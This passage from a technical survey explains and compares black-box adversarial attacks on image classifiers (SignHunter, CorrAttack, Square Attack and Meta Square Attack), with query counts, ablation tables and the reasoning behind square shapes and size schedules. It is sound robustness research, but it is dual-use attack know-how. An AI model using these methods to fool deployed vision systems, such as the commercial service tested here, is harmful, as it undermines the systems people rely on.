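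The early flips can fool a model on many images. On a standard model for handwritten digits, with the generous limit ε = 0.3, SignHunter fooled the model on every image and needed 12 queries on average. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2020), in *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks*, the conference version of their paper, report an average of 579 queries on a standard ImageNet model. They also attacked an ImageNet model trained on adversarial examples from several other models, with ε = 0.0625. Its error rate was 26.7% on clean images, 40.6% after 20 queries and 90.8% after 1,000. The first 20 queries cover only the whole image, the halves, the quarters, the eighths and a few sixteenths.

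With 5,000 queries per image and no access to gradients, SignHunter reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 47.2%. White-box PGD with ten restarts reduced it only slightly further, to 45.7%.

### Accelerated SignHunter: skip what earlier answers imply

*Accelerated Sign Hunter* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022) modifies SignHunter with a "branch-prune strategy" and a "stabilized hierarchical search". Pruning a search tree means skipping branches that don't need a test. In SignHunter's tree, the natural branch to skip is the second half of each section.

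In the toy image from the first section, flipping the four quarters changed the loss by −0.06, +0.02, −0.04 and +0.08. Flipping the whole image changes the loss by 0, and flipping the top half changes it by −0.04. If the loss is linear, the changes from the two halves must add up to the change from the whole image, so flipping the bottom half must change the loss by +0.04. The attack can therefore make that flip without querying the model.

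The same subtraction works at every level, as long as the attack records which flips it kept. SignHunter tests 1 + 2 + 4 + … + n sections, which is 2n − 1 when n is a power of two. If it inferred the result for the second half of every pair, it would test only n sections.

However, the saving depends on linearity. An inferred flip skips the acceptance test, so an error in one inference would carry over into the next.

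In later tests by Oe and colleagues on 19 ImageNet models, Accelerated SignHunter had a lower success rate than the original on every model after 100 queries. The difference was usually about one percentage point, but on a standard ResNet-50, the only model without defensive training, the accelerated version succeeded 38.8% of the time and the original 50.1%. After 1,000 queries, the rates on that model were 55.8% and 80.8%. If pruning had only removed unnecessary queries, the accelerated version should have had the higher success rate at a fixed query budget.

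### CorrAttack: predict the gain before testing

Parsimonious attack gets information about a block only by testing it. But neighbouring blocks often have similar gains, so testing one block also provides evidence about the blocks around it. *CorrAttack* (Huang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) uses this similarity to predict the gains of untested blocks.

Their attack describes each block with four numbers: its row, its column, its colour channel and a one-number summary of its content in the original image (the first principal component). It fits a Gaussian process to the gains it has measured. This is a statistical model that predicts a value from measurements at similar points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The attack then tests the block with the largest expected improvement,

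EI = σ [γ Φ(γ) + φ(γ)], with γ = (μ − best) / σ,

where μ is the predicted gain, σ is its uncertainty, "best" is the largest gain in memory, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution.

A block with a lower predicted gain can have a higher expected improvement if its prediction is more uncertain. Suppose the best gain in memory is 0.05. A block with a predicted gain of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.0008. A block with a predicted gain of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.0084. The attack tests the second block because it has a realistic chance of a gain much larger than 0.05.

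CorrAttack first measures a sample of about 3% of the blocks, then uses predictions to choose the next block. Like Parsimonious attack, it moves blocks from −ε to +ε, then from +ε to −ε, and then splits each block into four. It leaves a grid when no block has an expected improvement above a small threshold, so it doesn't have to test every block.

Old measurements become misleading as the perturbation changes. After CorrAttack keeps a change, it therefore deletes the results for nearby blocks, within one to three grid steps depending on block size. It also caps the number of stored results at about 9% of the number of blocks, dropping the oldest first. To justify deleting only nearby results, Huang and colleagues use one ImageNet image on ResNet-50, where changing a block had almost no influence on the effect of other blocks, except those close to it. They attribute this to the short reach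 of convolutions. With only one image and one type of network, the example is weak evidence that the pattern holds for others.

Huang and colleagues compared CorrAttack with the Parsimonious attack at ε = 0.05. Both attacks started with blocks 32 pixels wide. The budget was 10,000 queries per image, except on Google's commercial service, where it was 500.

| Target | Parsimonious: success, mean queries | CorrAttack: success, mean queries |
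|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100%, 365 | 100%, 130 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.7%, 432 | 100%, 150 |
| DenseNet-121 | 100%, 387 | 100%, 113 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 64.9%, 3,403 | 96.4%, 2,531 |
| ResNeXt, adversarially trained | 73.4%, 1,529 | 79.2%, 1,036 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 70%, 235 | 80%, 155 |

The Google test used ten images, so the difference in success there comes from one image. The results are much stronger on the three standard models, where CorrAttack needed about a third of the queries.

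It isn't clear how much of this comes from the predictions. Parsimonious attack starts with every block at −ε, which makes the whole picture darker, while CorrAttack starts with a random sign for each block. Meunier and colleagues found that random tiles often fool a model without any search, so CorrAttack may begin with an advantage. The CorrAttack paper's ablation tests the features but not the starting pattern. Including the summary of the block's content made only a small difference, reducing the mean from 2,682 to 2,531 queries in the targeted attack on ResNet-50. The predictions also have some direct evidence in their favor, since the attack found blocks with large gains within a few queries.

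Researchers are still working on better starting patterns. *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (2026) computes one from the image's frequencies before sending any query. Under what it calls mild assumptions, it proves that this pattern is closer on average to the true gradient signs than a random one. The attack uses only labels, but such a starting pattern could also be useful for score-based attacks.

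Huang and colleagues also tested a version that takes smaller steps (0.03) and tries both directions for each block. It needed 419 queries on ResNet-50, only slightly fewer than the Parsimonious attack. Predicting the gains therefore didn't help much when each test took two queries and changed the perturbation by less.

The predictions also take computing time. CorrAttack took 0.11 to 0.15 seconds per query and 15 to 20 seconds per image. BayesOpt, an earlier attack that fits a Gaussian process to the entire perturbation, took 29 to 41 seconds per query on the same machine. CorrAttack is faster because it works with four features instead of thousands of dimensions and discards old results.

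### Cost, undoing and memory compared

The table compares one pass over a grid of n blocks, or n sections for SignHunter. The third row is SignHunter with the pruning described above for the accelerated version, which infers the second half of each pair.

| Attack | Queries for one pass | Can it undo a bad change? | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | about 2n if half the blocks end at +ε | yes, in the removal round and on finer grids | the last gain of each block, for one round |
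| SignHunter | about 2n, including all larger sections | only in smaller pieces, until it restarts | the best loss |
| SignHunter with inferred halves | about n | only in smaller pieces, until it restarts | the best loss and the changes from larger sections |
| CorrAttack | no fixed number | yes, when it moves blocks back to −ε and on finer grids | recent results, except near a change it kept |

Undoing matters most for a change that helped at first and became harmful later, like block A in the four-block example. Parsimonious attack and CorrAttack can both undo the change to the whole block. SignHunter never tries the same section twice in one run, so it can correct such a change only if flipping a smaller section inside the original one raises the loss.

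Parsimonious attack and CorrAttack also make different assumptions about how stored gains become outdated. The queue in Parsimonious attack is reliable if gains only shrink, regardless of where the blocks are. CorrAttack allows gains to rise or fall but assumes that large changes happen close to the block it has just changed. SignHunter needs neither assumption because it stores no gains, but it can't use the result of one query to choose a better place for the next.

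The number of queries needed for a pass may explain why the best choice depends on the query budget. In the tests by Oe and colleagues, SignHunter beat Parsimonious attack on all 19 models after 100 queries, but Parsimonious attack was ahead on most of them after 1,000. SignHunter changes large parts of the image from its first query, whereas Parsimonious attack uses its first 64 or so queries only to measure gains. With a larger budget, that early delay matters less, and Parsimonious attack has more time to benefit from compact squares and the removal round.

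## Why do randomly placed squares work well?

Attacks on a fixed grid differ in how they choose the next block. Square Attack puts each square at a random position, without using a grid or measuring gains in advance. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, it still needed far fewer queries on average than Parsimonious attack or SignHunter.

### The steps of the attack

Under the L∞ limit, the attack works like this:

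1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel gets +ε or −ε at random.
2. Take the side h of the next square from a schedule that starts large and shrinks (the next section deals with the schedule).
3. Choose a position at random, with equal probability for every position where the whole square fits inside the image.
4. For each colour channel, draw +2ε or −2ε, add it to every value in the square and clip the result to the limit.
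5. Query the model and keep the change if the loss L rose. Stop when L is above zero, and otherwise return to step 2.

The only free parameter is p, the fraction of pixels in the first square. The ImageNet setting, p = 0.05, makes the first squares 50 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

### What free positions add

In a 224 × 224 image, a grid of blocks 50 pixels wide has only 16 whole blocks. A square of the same size that can be placed anywhere has 175 possible positions in each direction, or 30,625 altogether. The attack can therefore put a square over an area that a grid would split between several blocks.

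Freely placed squares also overlap, so a later square can correct part of an earlier one. In a simple example, the image is a single row of 12 values and each region is four values long. All gradients have the same size, so the loss rises whenever the number of correct signs rises.

```
gradient signs    + + + + + + − − − − − −
start             + − + − + − + − + − + −     6 right
4–7 set to +      + − + + + + + − + − + −     8 right
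7–10 set to −     + − + + + + − − − − + −    10 right
1–4 set to +      + + + + + + − − − − + −    11 right
9–12 set to −     + + + + + + − − − − − −    12 right
```

The first change gives value 7 the wrong sign, and the second corrects it. On a grid with blocks 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, the gradient changes sign inside the middle block, so a grid attack can get at most 10 of the 12 signs right unless it splits that block.

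Overlaps can also leave details smaller than a single square. If a second square covers all but a three-pixel-wide strip of the first, that strip stays in the perturbation. Only the last accepted square is certain to remain whole.

However, with random placement, the attack may use queries on an area it has already set correctly while leaving another untouched for a long time. Parsimonious attack, by contrast, measures every block at least once per pass.

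### Which shape holds the most filter positions?

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a geometric reason for using squares. At each position, a filter in the first layer of a convolutional network multiplies the pixels under it by its weights and adds up the results. If an attack changes some of those pixels by at most ε, the filter's output changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the changed pixels. This bound is largest when all the pixels under the filter change. A good region should therefore be one that the filter fits entirely inside at as many positions as possible.

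An a × b rectangle contains (a − m + 1)(b − m + 1) positions of an m × m filter, provided neither side is shorter than m. For 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter:

| Shape | Calculation | Filter positions inside |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| 4 × 9 | 2 × 7 | 14 |
| 3 × 12 | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| 2 × 18 | too narrow | 0 |

Multiplying out the formula shows why the square wins:

(a − m + 1)(b − m + 1) = ab − (m − 1)(a + b) + (m − 1)².

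The area ab is fixed, so the count depends only on a + b, which is half the perimeter. A square has the smallest perimeter of any rectangle with the same area.

Proposition 3 in the Square Attack paper extends this to every shape made of whole pixels. For k pixels, with k at least m², the largest possible count is

(a − m + 1)(b − m + 1) + max(r − m + 1, 0),

where a is √k rounded down, b is k/a rounded down, and r = k − ab is the number of pixels left over. With 40 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a and b are both 6 and r is 4. The 6 × 6 square contains 16 positions, and the four extra pixels, placed in a row along one side, add two more.

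This argument for squares is fairly weak because it covers only the first layer, and a large change there may not change the final scores. It also assumes convolution with overlapping filter positions, so it doesn't directly apply to vision transformers, whose patches don't overlap.

The calculation also uses an upper bound. To reach it, the sign of the change at each pixel would have to match the sign of the filter's weight there, but Square Attack uses one sign per channel. Take a 3 × 3 filter that detects vertical edges, with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. If all nine pixels under it change by the same amount, its output doesn't change at all. It responds only where it crosses the left or right side of the square, and for a filter like this a tall, thin region would be better than a compact one. (At the start of the attack the change inside a square isn't uniform,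 because the stripes that already have the new sign stay as they are.)

The predicted advantage is also small for large squares. A 7 × 7 filter, the size in ResNet-50's first layer, fits in 1,936 positions in a 50 × 50 square. It fits in 1,840 positions, only 5% fewer, in a 29 × 86 rectangle, which has almost the same area. Shape greatly affects the count only when the region is not much larger than the filter.

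Other attacks do well with shapes that rank low under the proposition. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) paints thin, visible bars over an image. At a nominal 1% of the image area, each bar is 24 pixels long and one pixel wide, so a 3 × 3 filter never fits inside a single bar. With up to 5,000 queries per image, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 90.0% of images and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on 95.2%. Patch-RS, which uses a single compact patch, fooled them on 82.4% and 80.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because the bars are spread over the image while the patch stays in one place. Both attacks are also allowed to replace pixels completely, which the L∞ limit forbids.

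*Art-Attack* (2022) builds perturbations from many overlapping shapes. Adding more circles made the attack more successful and reduced the number of queries, but with triangles and rectangles, performance levelled off and then fell as more were added. The best shape may therefore depend on how an attack combines its regions.

### Separating the effects of shape, sign and start

The ablation in the Square Attack paper is better evidence, because it changes one part of the attack at a time. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on all the images it attacked, so the average query counts don't leave out any hard images.

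| Region | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered pixels | independent | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered pixels | independent | random values | 393 | 132 |
| scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
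| square | one per channel | random values | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per channel | random squares | 90 | 20 |
| square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The scattered versions change as many pixels as the squares do, but pick them from all over the image. Gathering the pixels into a square cut the mean by 62% with independent signs and by 78% with one sign per channel. No other change in the table had such a large effect.

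Using the same sign for every changed pixel in a channel cut the mean number of queries by 52% for squares but only 15% for scattered pixels. That fits the theory of shared signs, because gradients at scattered pixels are less likely to have the same sign.

The same theory doesn't explain why squares do so much better than scattered pixels when all the signs are independent. One possible explanation is that a square can land on an area where the current perturbation is bad. Suppose all gradients have the same size and 55% of the signs in one colour channel are right. If the attack gives 2,500 scattered pixels new random signs, about 50% of those will be right, so the trial loses 125 right signs on average. Such a change would raise the loss only about once in 5,000 attempts. A 50 × 50 square, however, may land on an area where only 45% of the signs are right, and new random signs there gain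 125 right signs on average. Scattered pixels don't offer this gain because their share of right signs is always close to the average for the whole image.

This reasoning uses the linear approximation, and the ablation doesn't test it separately. The filter argument is another possible explanation. If 5% of the pixels change and they are scattered at random, a 3 × 3 filter covers fewer than one changed pixel on average, while a filter inside a changed square covers nine.

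In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, Wang (2022) changed up to 16 random squares before each query. The results are consistent with the first explanation.

| Squares per query | Inception v3: mean queries | ResNet-50: mean queries | VGG-16-BN: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 78 | 32 |
| 2 | 225 | 84 | 32 |
| 4 | 253 | 102 | 36 |
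| 8 | 345 | 139 | 53 |
| 16 | 431 | 194 | 78 |

With more squares, each trial gets closer to an average sample of the image. The attack also accepts or rejects all the squares together, so one harmful square can cause it to reject several useful ones. But if the squares keep their usual size, the changed area grows too. Sixteen random squares that each cover 5% of the image would together cover about 56% of it. The extra queries may therefore come from changing too much of the image at once, regardless of the number of squares.

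**Colour channels.** Using the same sign in all three channels raised the mean from 73 to 129, so it seems to help if the signs can differ. But a preference for matching signs can help slightly. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) trained a small network to choose the signs based on how well each of the eight combinations had recently worked. Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, it chose "all plus" and "all minus" with a probability of about 0.18 each, compared with 0.125 for a uniform choice. On another such model, with Square Attack's usual sizes, learned signs lowered robust accuracy after 2,500 queries from 70.8% to 69.9%. After 500 queries, however, they had done slightly worse, with robust accuracy at 81.0% instead of 80.6%.

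**Rectangles.** The comparison between squares and rectangles changed area as well as shape, so it isn't a direct test of Proposition 3. Andriushchenko and colleagues multiplied the square's width and height by separate random numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The rectangles have the same average area as the square, but half of them have less than about 40% of that area, and a few are several times larger. Half of the rectangles are also at least three times as long as they are wide.

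The rise from 73 to 93 queries could therefore come from the shape, the varying area or both. The filter count alone predicts only a small disadvantage for a 3:1 rectangle at the size of the first squares. Long rectangles should also do worse regardless of the filters, because their pixels are farther apart and the gradients of those pixels agree less often. A test with rectangles of fixed area would show how much shape matters, but the ablation doesn't include one.

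Starting from vertical stripes instead of random values lowered the mean number of queries for squares from 91 to 73 and the median from 26 to 11. For scattered pixels, stripes cut the median from 132 to 48 but left the mean about the same. Stripes therefore help most on easier images, where the starting pattern contributes much of the attack's success. On hard images, the attack sends hundreds of queries after the start, and the starting pattern matters less.

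Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they found convolutional networks especially sensitive to them. They don't explain why vertical stripes did better than horizontal ones. Random seeds probably don't explain the gap, since ten runs of the full attack gave a mean of 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2. But all the versions attacked the same network, so the starts could rank differently on another.

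The proof of convergence covers a version of the attack that uses squares with independent signs. In the ablation, this version needed 153 queries, more than twice as many as the version people actually use. The proof also assumes that a square extending past one edge of the image continues from the opposite edge.

### How it compares with earlier attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with five earlier attacks on three normally trained ImageNet models, at ε = 0.05 and with up to 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

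| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | – | – |
| Evolution on tiles, CMA | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| Evolution on tiles, diagonal CMA, only ±ε | 2.3%, 424, 20 | 1.2%, 417, 20 | 0.5%, 211, 2 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
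| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

Square Attack needed the fewest queries on average on all three models, and no attack failed less often. SignHunter needed between 1.8 and 3 times as many queries on average, and Square Attack's lower failure rate makes this difference more convincing. Only the ±ε tile attack had a lower median than Square Attack, and only on Inception v3, where it failed on 2.3% of the images.

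The Square Attack paper reports its own runs of Bandits and SignHunter but takes the results for Parsimonious attack and the tile attacks from the original papers, so those attacks may have been tested on different images. Wang later reran Square Attack on the same three models and got almost the same mean query counts (217, 78 and 31). Bandits again needed far more, with means of 1,339, 854 and 596.

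Squares account for only part of this lead. On ResNet-50, even the weakest version in the ablation, with scattered pixels and independent signs, averaged around 400 queries and never failed, while Bandits averaged 727 and failed on 1.4% of the images. Random search using only the values +ε and −ε is therefore already a strong method. The attack beat SignHunter's 129 queries only when it used squares or rectangles with one sign per channel, which averaged 73 and 93 queries respectively. Squares with independent signs took 153.

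The advantage over a grid is harder to isolate, because Parsimonious attack also differs from Square Attack in its starting pattern and in how it tests blocks. A direct test would compare Square Attack with free positions to the same attack with positions restricted to multiples of h. The ablation doesn't include this comparison, so the claim that free positions help rests mainly on the reasoning about overlaps.

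The attack also worked well when it had to produce one particular wrong class. On Inception v3, with a limit of 100,000 queries, it succeeded on every image and averaged 4,584 queries, compared with 6,662 for the next best, the CMA tile attack. For this task, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced L with the cross-entropy for the target class. With the original type of loss, the strongest competing class kept changing from query to query, and they suspect that this made successive changes to the image cancel each other out.

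The attack needs many more queries when the limit is tighter. At ε = 4/255, where the changes are hard to see, the mean rose to 1,013 queries on Inception v3, 652 on ResNet-50 and 424 on VGG. The failure rate on Inception v3 rose from 0.3% to 5.4%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried squares, but no other shape, on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels and so cover a wider area. Square Attack fooled all three networks on every image, with means of 48 to 86 queries. This shows that squares work on these networks, but not that they are the best choice.

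### Squares rarely reach the edges

Randomly placed squares are more likely to change pixels near the centre than near the edges, even though every position is equally likely. Each square must fit inside the image, so when w = 224 and h = 50, a corner pixel lies in only one of the 30,625 possible squares, while a pixel near the centre lies in 2,500 (50 × 50).

| Pixel | Squares that contain it | Chance per query |
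|---|---|---|
| corner | 1 | 0.003% |
| middle of one side | 50 | 0.16% |
| 10th from one side, centred along it | 500 | 1.6% |
| at least 50th from every side | 2,500 | 8.2% |

Only the central 126 × 126 pixels, about 32% of the image, have the full 8.2% chance of being covered. The uneven border gets narrower as the squares shrink, but a corner pixel becomes even less likely to be covered, because smaller squares have more possible positions and still only one includes the corner. Over 10,000 queries, the chance that any square covers a given corner pixel is at most 28%, so in most runs the pixel keeps the sign of its original stripe to the end.

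The code can make this slightly worse. In Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, the random function rounds down and never returns the last valid position. No square therefore reaches the bottom row or the right-hand column. In a 224 × 224 image, that leaves 447 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, with their starting signs. (The library also uses the same squares and signs for every image in a batch, so the results for those images are not fully independent.)

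It isn't clear whether the uneven coverage helps or hurts. Photographs often have their main object near the centre, where the extra squares could be useful. If an important object touches the edge, the attack will be slow to change it. This probably matters little on most images, because an attack can succeed even if only a minority of the values have the right sign. A five-pixel band around the edge also makes up less than 9% of a 224 × 224 image.

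No published experiment seems to isolate this effect. Yatsura and colleagues trained networks to choose the size and signs of the squares, but drew their positions uniformly at random. They suggested learned positions and shapes other than squares as future work.

It would be easy to test whether changing central pixels more often helps, by comparing the usual attack on the same images with either of two versions that give every pixel an equal chance of changing. In the first, squares wrap around the edges, as in the convergence proof, and each pixel has a 5% chance of changing. But a wrapped square can join pixels from opposite sides of the image, and there is no reason to expect their gradients to agree. The second version avoids that problem by letting squares extend past the edge and cutting off the part outside. Each pixel then lies in 2,500 of 74,529 possible squares, or 3.4%, although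 squares near the edge change fewer pixels.

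## How large should the area be, and when should it shrink?

On an image 224 pixels wide, Square Attack starts with squares 50 pixels wide and ends, if it uses its whole query budget, with squares 3 pixels wide. A large square can change the loss a lot in one query, but it usually covers some pixels where the gradient points the other way. Shrinking the square lets the attack follow the gradient more closely, but each query then changes the loss only a little. Because queries are limited, the attack has to divide them among square sizes.

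### Large regions first

Suppose the image is a single row of 16 values, with gradients that all have the same size. These are the successful changes in one possible attack:

```
gradient signs    + + + − − + + + − − − + + − − −
start             + − + − + − + − + − + − + − + −     8 right
1–8 set to +      + + + + + + + + + − + − + − + −    10 right
9–16 set to −     + + + + + + + + − − − − − − − −    12 right
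4–5 set to −      + + + − − + + + − − − − − − − −    14 right
12–13 set to +    + + + − − + + + − − − + + − − −    16 right
```

After the first two changes, no region of four or more values can raise the loss, so the attack has to switch to shorter ones. Starting with regions of two values would have required eight successful changes instead of four, because each change could have corrected only one sign.

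Small regions are also harder to place. A region of two values has 15 possible positions and two possible signs, so there are 30 options. After the two large changes, only two of these options raise the loss. An attack that picks at random would need 15 queries on average to find one of them and another 30 to find the other. Late in an attack, most queries therefore fail, and each success gains little.

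*Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024), which attacks models that rate image quality, shrinks the squares for the same reason, so that a broad search comes first and local improvements follow. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare the shrinking squares to the way gradient-based optimisers reduce their step size.

### Square Attack's schedule

The side h of the square is w√p, rounded to the nearest whole number, where w is the image width and p is the fraction of pixels in the square. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Each halving shortens the side by about 29%. For w = 224 and a starting value of p = 0.05, the sizes are:

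| Queries, up to | p | Side in pixels | Total area of the squares tried, in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 35 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.25% | 25 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 | 5.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 | 3.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 | 1.4 |
| 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 | 0.4 |

The last column is the number of queries at each size multiplied by the area of one square. The attack covers the image most thoroughly with squares 18 pixels wide. With squares 3 pixels wide, it can cover at most 36% of the image, even if none overlap, so the final stage refines only scattered spots.

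The attack follows this schedule regardless of its progress, whereas the Parsimonious attack splits its blocks only after it has worked through the current grid.

Most attacks on normally trained models end before the later rows of the table. On ResNet-50, the median was 11 queries, so about half of the attacks ended before or just after the first halving.

This may be why the starting size made little difference there. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values of p between 0.0125 and 0.4, which give first squares between 25 and 142 pixels wide. Every version succeeded on all the images, with a mean below 140 queries and a median below 20. They conclude that the attack isn't sensitive to p, but the best value, 0.05, gave a mean of 73, so a poor choice could nearly double the mean number of queries and eliminate Square Attack's lead over SignHunter.

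Andriushchenko and colleagues also varied p between experiments. They set it to 0.05 for normally trained ImageNet models, 0.01 for targeted attacks on ImageNet, 0.3 for most tests on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, and 0.8 for two adversarially trained digit models.

### Robust models and small budgets

For other query budgets, Square Attack rescales the schedule, halving p after the same fractions of the budget (0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and so on). With 500 queries, the first halving comes before the second query, and the squares are at most 6 pixels wide from query 200 on.

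AutoAttack uses different settings. Croce and Hein start with p = 0.8 and keep the halving points for 10,000 queries, although their attack stops after 5,000. Its squares are therefore much larger at every point in the attack:

| Query | Original schedule, budget 500 | Original schedule, budget 5,000 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 pixels | 35 pixels | 142 pixels |
| 75 | 13 | 25 | 100 |
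| 250 | 6 | 18 | 71 |
| 450 | 3 | 18 | 71 |
| 2,500 | – | 6 | 35 |
| 4,500 | – | 3 | 25 |

Yatsura and colleagues compared the two schedules in 2021 on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with ε = 4/255. After 500 queries, the original schedule had reduced the model's accuracy from 63.4% to 59.8%. AutoAttack's schedule, which used larger squares, had reduced it to 54.6%, causing the model to misclassify more than twice as many additional images. After 5,000 queries, accuracy was 48.6% with the original schedule and 48.1% with AutoAttack's, a difference well within measurement error.

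This comparison changes both the starting size and the rescaling, so it doesn't show which matters more. One plausible reason for the early gap is that adversarially trained models seem to have smoother gradients, which would let larger squares work well for longer. Another is that the original schedule uses tiny squares for most of a 500-query budget.

On CIFAR-10, where the original schedule starts with p = 0.3 by default, large squares helped only at first. Yatsura and colleagues attacked 16 adversarially trained models with ε = 8/255, using 1,000 test images. Averaged over the models, robust accuracy was:

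| Schedule | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 68.6% | 61.9% | 58.6% |
| AutoAttack | 72.9% | 68.7% | 63.3% | 60.3% |

AutoAttack's schedule did better than the original schedule on all 16 models after 500 queries but worse on all 16 after 5,000, although the final difference on one model was only 0.1 points. The trade-off predicts this pattern, since AutoAttack's squares are still 4 pixels wide after 5,000 queries on these 32-pixel-wide images, while the original schedule's squares have shrunk to single pixels.

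On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's version of Square Attack therefore shrinks the squares too slowly for its query budget. This probably matters mainly for defences with masked gradients, where AutoAttack relies on Square Attack.

### Meta Square Attack: a network that sets the size

Yatsura and colleagues' Meta Square Attack replaces these hand-made schedules with a small neural network that chooses the size of each square based on the attack's progress. The attack keeps the striped start, the random positions and the acceptance test. The network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each and takes two numbers as input.

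The first is the time elapsed, log₂(t/5,000 + 1), where t is the current query number. It rises from 0 to 1 over 5,000 queries.

The second is the recent rate of accepted changes, a running average that the attack updates after every query:

R_t = γ R_(t−1) + (1 − γ) r_t / 0.25.

Here r_t is 1 if the last change raised the loss and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls how quickly old results lose their influence. R starts at 1, which corresponds to one accepted change in four. If γ were 0.9, a rejection would lower R from 1 to 0.9, and an acceptance would raise it from 1 to 1.3. After 20 rejections in a row from the start, R would be 0.12.

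The network turns these inputs into a number s′, and the attack converts s′ into a side length:

h = 1 + (h_max − 1) / (1 + e^(−s′)), rounded down,

where h_max is the largest side allowed. If the largest square fills the image, s′ = 0 gives a square 16 pixels wide on a CIFAR-10 image and 112 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. Because the output is relative to the image size, the same network can be used on larger images without retraining.

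Yatsura and colleagues trained the network on a single model, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 whose weights they had. They ran attacks of 1,000 queries on 1,000 images, none of which they later used for testing, and adjusted the network to make each query raise the loss as much as possible. They chose a model that an attacker could train with little compute. Once the network is trained, the attack needs only scores from its target.

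Rounding made training harder because a tiny change in s′ usually leaves the rounded side the same, and so doesn't show whether a larger square would be better. During training, the attack therefore used squares with fractional sides. In a square 5.8 pixels wide, the central 5 × 5 pixels changed fully to the new value, and a border one pixel wide moved only part of the way, 40% along the sides and 16% at the corners.

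The training also credits each choice only with the immediate rise in the loss, so the network gets no extra reward if a square makes later squares more useful. Yatsura and colleagues accept this bias because tracing the effect of each choice through a thousand queries would make the training signal very noisy.

**Colours.** The network that chooses the signs, mentioned in the previous section, scores each combination of signs based on the time elapsed and the combination's recent success rate. The attack turns these scores into probabilities and guarantees each combination a minimum chance, so it never stops trying any of them.

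### How much the learned sizes help

On average across the 16 CIFAR-10 models, Meta Square Attack lowered robust accuracy further than the better of the two hand-made schedules did, by 4.29 percentage points after 500 queries, 3.87 after 1,000, 1.63 after 2,500 and 0.38 after 5,000. The difference on individual models ranged from 3.1 to 5.6 points after 500 queries and from −0.1 to 1.0 after 5,000.

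Meta Square Attack brought the average robust accuracy down to 68.6% with 500 queries, while the original schedule needed 1,000 to do the same.

To separate the effect of size from that of colour, Yatsura and colleagues combined each size schedule with both random and learned signs on one of these models. Robust accuracy was:

| Sizes | Signs | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries |
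|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | random | 80.6% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Original | learned | 81.0% | 76.4% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| AutoAttack | random | 80.0% | 76.8% | 72.2% | 69.2% |
| AutoAttack | learned | 79.9% | 76.7% | 71.6% | 68.8% |
| Learned | random | 76.9% | 73.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Learned | learned | 76.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 67.2% |

After 500 queries, all of the improvement comes from the learned sizes. After 2,500, the learned sizes and learned signs contribute about equally. After 5,000, the learned sizes are no better than the original schedule, and the remaining improvement comes from the learned signs.

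The other models show the same pattern. After 5,000 queries, the average robust accuracy over all 16 models was 58.7% with learned sizes and random signs, compared with 58.6% with the original hand-made schedule. The network was trained on attacks of only 1,000 queries, so it had to extrapolate to later stages, and training on longer attacks might help. The hand-made schedule may also already be close to the best for 5,000 queries.

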